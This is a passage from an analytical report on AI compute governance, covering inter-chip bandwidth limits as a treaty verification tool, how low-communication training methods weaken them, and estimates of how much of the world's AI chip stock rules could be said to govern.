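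In the 128-replica example, where each chip sends 12.7 GB of gradients per step, a training step would take roughly three times as long if every chip could send 1 GB/s outside its replica's group of 128 chips. It would take roughly 275 times as long if the whole group had to share 1 GB/s. A rule that didn't specify whether the limit applied to each chip or to the whole group could therefore be either a nuisance or close to a ban.

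*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar limit to check how owners use their chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but very little bandwidth to the outside, enough to send and receive text but not gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the restriction but wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes.

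The gap between the two kinds of traffic is very large. To make ordinary data-parallel training a hundred times slower in the same example, inspectors would have to limit each group of 128 H100s to about 22 Gbps. A group running the same model at 40 per cent of its rated speed could process at most 63,000 tokens per second, which at four bytes per token is only about 2 megabits per second (Mbps) of text.

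### What low-communication training does to these limits

Methods such as DiLoCo make a bandwidth limit less useful because they remove most of the traffic it is meant to block. If the groups exchanged 4-bit updates every 500 steps, they would send 2,000 times less data. Under the 22 Gbps limit, the exchanges would then add about 5 per cent to the training time instead of increasing it a hundredfold. Epoch AI's rule implies that a run with 128 replicas would also need about 2.6 times the computation to reach the same quality, but that is a much smaller penalty than the hundredfold slowdown. Nobody has shown that this combination works on a model with 405 billion weights.

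Inspectors could restore the hundredfold slowdown by lowering the limit to about 11 Mbps per group, which is still around five times what text needs. But installing a new 810 GB model over that connection would take almost a week, and services that handle images or video might not work at all. If developers compressed their updates further, the limit would have to fall again. Ansari cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that, for this reason, the long-term usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable."

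Scher and Thiergart acknowledge a similar problem with exempting small facilities. They suggest that inspectors could exclude data centres with only a few AI chips, but note that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. They add that without an agreement, large runs would probably take place in a few big data centres, but a government that intended to break an agreement would have a reason to spread its run over many smaller sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor those too.

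This is a strong argument against basing a size limit on where companies train today, since they have no reason yet to avoid large clusters. It also helps explain why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres.

Bandwidth limits play a smaller role in MIRI's later draft agreement. The body that runs the agreement could restrict bandwidth between chips, or between chips and their data centre's network, to help inspectors distinguish permitted work from banned training. These restrictions would apply inside facilities that inspectors already monitored. Slow external links would make a large cluster easier to check, but they wouldn't exempt it.

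### Looking inside the node

At the end of *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) briefly suggest that export controls might pay more attention to networking equipment inside nodes and to the bandwidth and latency of GPU memory. They think this could give regulators more precise control over who can use chips for large-scale training, but they propose no thresholds.

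The networking part makes sense because DiLoCo doesn't reduce traffic inside a replica. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether traffic from tensor and pipeline parallelism can be reduced similarly. If it can, links inside the node will also matter less.

MIRI's draft counts memory capacity, while Kryś and colleagues are concerned with memory speed. The L40S has poor links and fairly slow memory, so it would probably attract little attention under their approach, but 27 of these cards in one building would be a covered cluster under MIRI's draft.

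## How much does leaving chips out change the measured share of governed compute?

Leaving out data-centre chips without fast links would probably change the coverage share by no more than two or three percentage points today, because these chips seem to be a small part of the world's stock. Some less obvious choices matter more, such as whether to count chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

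### The world's stock of AI chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, which also covers AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, gives a later figure of about 20 million sold in total, over 10 million of them in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which implies that about 16 million were running by the end of 2025.

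Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites Stanford University's AI Index for a figure of 17.1 million in early 2026. This is probably not an independent check, because the growth rate and NVIDIA share it quotes match Epoch AI's.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it grew at a steady rate, makers had sold about 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. The calculations below use the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 because the best evidence on prices and models is from that period.

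Most chip makers don't publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them. For NVIDIA, it takes the company's revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. Figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check. He said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

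The other estimates are less certain. In March 2026, a disclosure by Amazon led Epoch AI to cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100, this cut removed more than 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit speeds usually gives about the same ratio, but Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100 by its reported 8-bit speed and 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed. Neither ratio accounts for chip-to-chip links.

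### How much of the stock is weakly linked

Epoch AI breaks down its totals by maker, model and quarter. No published estimate seems to break them down by the speed of the links between chips, so the part that comes from chips without fast links has to be estimated from other evidence.

Epoch AI mostly tracks the makers' flagship chips, which generally have a scale-up interconnect. Its figures don't separate out the PCIe versions of the A100 and H100, but owners can connect those cards through NVLink by adding a bridge. The main weakly linked data-centre chips are NVIDIA's L40 family, which includes the L40S. Epoch AI rounds their sales down to zero, but NVIDIA's revenue from them is still in the data, so Epoch AI's model counts that money as spending on H100s.

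One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate for the price of an H100 that year is about $30,700. If both chips provided the same amount of arithmetic per dollar, those sales would equal 65,000 to 98,000 H100-equivalents. But the L40 probably provided more arithmetic per dollar, and sales continued after 2023. Three years of sales at $3 billion a year, with twice as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100, would equal about 590,000 H100-equivalents.

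That puts the L40 family at between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the 20 million. A much higher figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. Epoch AI estimates in its model that the H100's generation brought in about $126 billion, while Huang put it at $100 billion, so L40 sales could account for some of the difference. But Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that those sales came close to $20 billion. Even $20 billion of L40 cards, at twice the H100's arithmetic per dollar, would equal only about 1.3 million H100s, or 7 per cent of the stock.

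Chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track could add to this. Epoch AI thinks they are less than 10 per cent of the world's capacity, though it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. If they made up the full 10 per cent and were all weakly linked, and L40 sales had reached $20 billion, weakly linked chips would be about 16 per cent of the stock. That is an extreme case, partly because the untracked chips include Cerebras's wafers, which hardly need external links.

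Gaming cards might matter more than any of these. Epoch AI leaves them out and notes that close to 90 per cent of NVIDIA's revenue in recent years has come from data centres. But revenue understates how much arithmetic gaming cards can do, because they offer more of it per dollar. An RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 and is about 0.3 of an H100, which is roughly five times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 offers. NVIDIA's sales outside data centres were about $15 billion in the year to January 2025. If all of that had been spent on RTX 4090s at their launch price, it would have added nearly 3 million H100-equivalents in a single year. The true figure is uncertain because those sales include professional cards and chips for cars, but including gaming cards would change the total much more than including or excluding the L40.

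Excluding chips because they come in small servers would also have a large effect. NVIDIA sold most of the H100's generation for use in servers of up to eight GPUs, and the 4.3 million in Epoch AI's model are more than a fifth of the world's stock. Owners can regroup these servers into large clusters, so leaving them out would miss a lot of hardware suitable for frontier training.

The exact cut-off for link speed matters less. Setting it at 600 GB/s, as the 2022 export rule did, would also exclude the A800 and H800. These chips made up about 20 per cent of NVIDIA's sales until the US government banned them in October 2023. Based on Epoch AI's revenue and price figures, they amount to at most roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 per cent of the stock.

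### A worked example

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. Rules govern 15 million of them, all cluster-capable. The other 5 million are ungoverned, and of these, 2 million are cluster-capable and 3 million are weakly linked. These numbers are invented, and the weakly linked group is probably several times larger than in reality, which makes its effect easier to see.

If every chip counts, the coverage share is 15/20, or 75 per cent. Without the weakly linked chips, it is 15/17, or 88 per cent. The 13-point increase comes entirely from the change in definition, because nobody has inspected or registered any more chips.

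With more realistic proportions, the increase is much smaller. If 15 million of 20 million units are governed and the L40 family accounts for 590,000 of the ungoverned ones, excluding it raises the share from 75 to 77 per cent. At the lower estimate of 65,000, the share rises by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The example also assumes that no weakly linked chips are governed. If the rules covered all 3 million of them, the governed share would be 90 per cent (18/20) with those chips included and 88 per cent (15/17) without them. Excluding a group raises the share only if the rules cover a smaller fraction of that group than of the whole stock. For the count to be consistent, the excluded chips have to be removed from both the governed total and the overall total.

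Mixing up chips sold and chips in operation can cause a larger error. Suppose inspectors find 15 million H100-equivalents installed in declared data centres at the end of 2025. Dividing by the 20 million sold gives 75 per cent, but dividing by the 16 million in operation gives 94 per cent. The other 4 million are in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. They can't train anything yet, but someone could divert them before they reach a declared site, so a measurer should at least report them separately.

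### Weights instead of a cut-off

Under a cut-off, a weakly linked chip counts as either one full unit or nothing. A weight w between zero and one would be more realistic if a measurer could find the right value. The coverage share would then be G / (G + U + wW), where G is governed units, U is ungoverned cluster-capable units and W is ungoverned weakly linked units.

The weight could be based on the penalty for training many replicas separately. Epoch AI estimates that training this way on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much compute. If this penalty follows a power law in the number of nodes N, the useful fraction of the compute is N^−0.195, because 8^−0.195 = 1/1.5. That fraction is 0.41 for 100 nodes and 0.17 for 10,000.

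The weight given to these chips could also be based on the efficiency of a weakly linked cluster. Fire-Flyer 2 ran at 42 per cent of its chips' rated speed on a small language model, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for A100s with full NVLink on much larger models. The ratio suggests a weight of about 0.8.

| Weight for weakly linked chips | Basis | Units counted | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
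| 1 | Full count | 20.0 million | 75% |
| 0.8 | Efficiency of Fire-Flyer 2 | 19.4 million | 77% |
| 0.41 | Replica penalty, 100 nodes | 18.2 million | 82% |
| 0.17 | Replica penalty, 10,000 nodes | 17.5 million | 86% |
| 0 | Weakly linked chips left out | 17.0 million | 88% |

The two middle shares based on the replica penalty are only illustrative. The researchers measured that penalty on replicas with fast internal links, so it includes the loss from synchronising rarely but not the loss from slow links inside a replica. For a single large cluster of L40S cards, N is 1 and the formula gives the cards full weight, even though their links would slow them down. A developer who used many such clusters would suffer both losses. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.41 gives a weight of 0.33 and a share of 83 per cent, but nobody has tested whether the two losses multiply in this way.

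The replica penalty also depends on the run, not the chip. The same card would have a weight of 0.67 in a run across eight sites and 0.41 in a run across 100, so an inventory can't give it a single weight. A run using 3 million H100-equivalents would need 30,000 at each of 100 sites, or about 82,000 L40S cards, but only about 820 cards at each of 10,000 sites. The weight for 10,000 sites is an extrapolation from experiments with eight replicas.

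There is also no reason to apply the penalty only to weakly linked chips. If the 2 million ungoverned cluster-capable units were also scattered over the same 100 sites, the same penalty would apply to them. The total would then be 15 million plus 0.41 times 5 million, giving a governed share of 88 per cent. The filtered count gives the same share, but it leaves out weakly linked chips, while this count discounts all ungoverned chips because they are scattered.

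Epoch AI has built an index of chips' capacity to run AI agents, rather than to train models. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once, taking into account its memory, its support for low-precision arithmetic and the speed of its links. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips provided about 50 per cent of the world's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents. Rules that reached only Blackwell chips would therefore cover about 50 or 73 per cent of the world's compute, depending on the measure.

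The index gives a definite answer because it assumes a fixed workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of existing context and about 1,000 new ones. Even so, when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated throughput. A similar index for training would have to fix the model, batch size and number of chips, and would give different weights for a run of 10^24 operations and one of 10^27.

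Epoch AI says that plain H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually a tighter limit than bandwidth. This measure is reasonable for comparing an H100 with a TPU, since both have fast links, but it is much less reliable for an L40S, which lacks them.

The share in the example falls between 75 and 88 per cent, whatever weight a measurer chooses. A measurer can calculate both limits without a theory of distributed training, which makes them more useful than a weighted figure that looks precise but depends on a guess about how someone might use the chips.

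### How a high share can mislead

In the example, the filtered share is 88 per cent, so 2 million cluster-capable units remain ungoverned. That is more than six times the size of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's December 2025 comparison, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But even a site three times as large as the one in the December comparison would hold less than half as much compute as the ungoverned group.

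The earlier estimate of the chips needed to match Grok 4's training in 100 days implies that 2 million H100s would be enough for almost 14 such runs at once, if their owners gathered them into suitable clusters. The chips might belong to thousands of companies with no interest in doing so, and the share doesn't measure that either.

The limits that Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's draft treaty, such as the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, are fixed amounts that don't rise with the world's stock of chips. If the danger comes from a model trained with a certain amount of computation, the number of unmonitored chips determines how soon somebody could train it. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 2 million H100s could do the work of 68 runs at that threshold every day. Adding governed chips would raise the coverage share without reducing the number of unmonitored chips.

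Because the stock of chips is growing so fast, the filtered share can rise even while ungoverned capacity grows. Suppose governed capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, from 15 million to 39 million, while ungoverned cluster-capable capacity doubles from 2 million to 4 million. The filtered share rises from 88 to 91 per cent, but a cheat has twice as much hardware to draw on. Each ungoverned chip also becomes more useful over time because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data make models trained with a given amount of computation more capable.

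Smuggling could matter even if it involves only a small share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling. At about $35,000 per GPU, a typical listed price for H100 servers, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 H100s, which would be 0.4 per cent of the world's stock but more than five times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.

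The gap would be larger if rules missed all the compute China can access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. If rules covered the rest of the 20 million, the coverage share would be 86 per cent, but the missing compute would still be more than nine times that of the largest site in Epoch AI's comparison.

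The share is useful if the main worry is that an ungoverned developer could overtake the governed ones, because its capacity relative to theirs then matters. An ungoverned stock that stays the same size becomes less worrying as everyone else's grows. Even then, the capacity one developer could assemble is more relevant than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under a quarter of the operating stock. A scheme that reached only those three would have a low coverage share, even though it covered some of the world's most capable models.

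### Three ways to report the same stock

Someone using the example's data could publish the full count and report that rules govern 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. Other researchers can check this figure against public sales estimates, and it doesn't depend on a judgment about chip-to-chip links. But it treats an L40S as equal to an H100 per unit of arithmetic, so it probably understates the share of frontier training capacity that the rules govern.

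The filtered version would read "Rules govern 88 per cent of cluster-capable AI compute." This is accurate as long as readers notice the word "cluster-capable", which a headline would probably omit. The figure is also harder to check, because Epoch AI rounds sales of the main excluded chip to zero. If engineers found a better way to train over slow links, the figure would become misleading even though no chip had moved, and readers couldn't tell this from the published number.

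A third version would give a range and the quantities behind it: "Rules govern between 75 and 88 per cent of AI compute, depending on how much weakly linked chips count. The rules do not cover 2 million cluster-capable units and 3 million weakly linked ones." This version is longer, but readers who disagree about weak links can calculate their own figure. It also includes the number that matters most for an absolute limit.

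The third version is the best of these, provided that the measurer also reports the uncertainty in the quantities. Inspectors can count governed chips directly, but a measurer may have to estimate the ungoverned ones by subtracting that count from an estimate of the world's stock. If 15 million chips are governed and the true total is between 18 million and 22 million, the ungoverned stock is between 3 million and 7 million. An error of 10 per cent in the total thus becomes an error of 40 per cent in the ungoverned stock. The full-count share would range from 68 to 83 per cent, so the estimation error alone is slightly larger than the effect of leaving out the weakly linked chips.

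A second method of estimating the remainder would help. ChinaTalk made two independent estimates of China's compute, one from the supply of chips and the other from how much computing the country's models would need for training and use. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to observe.
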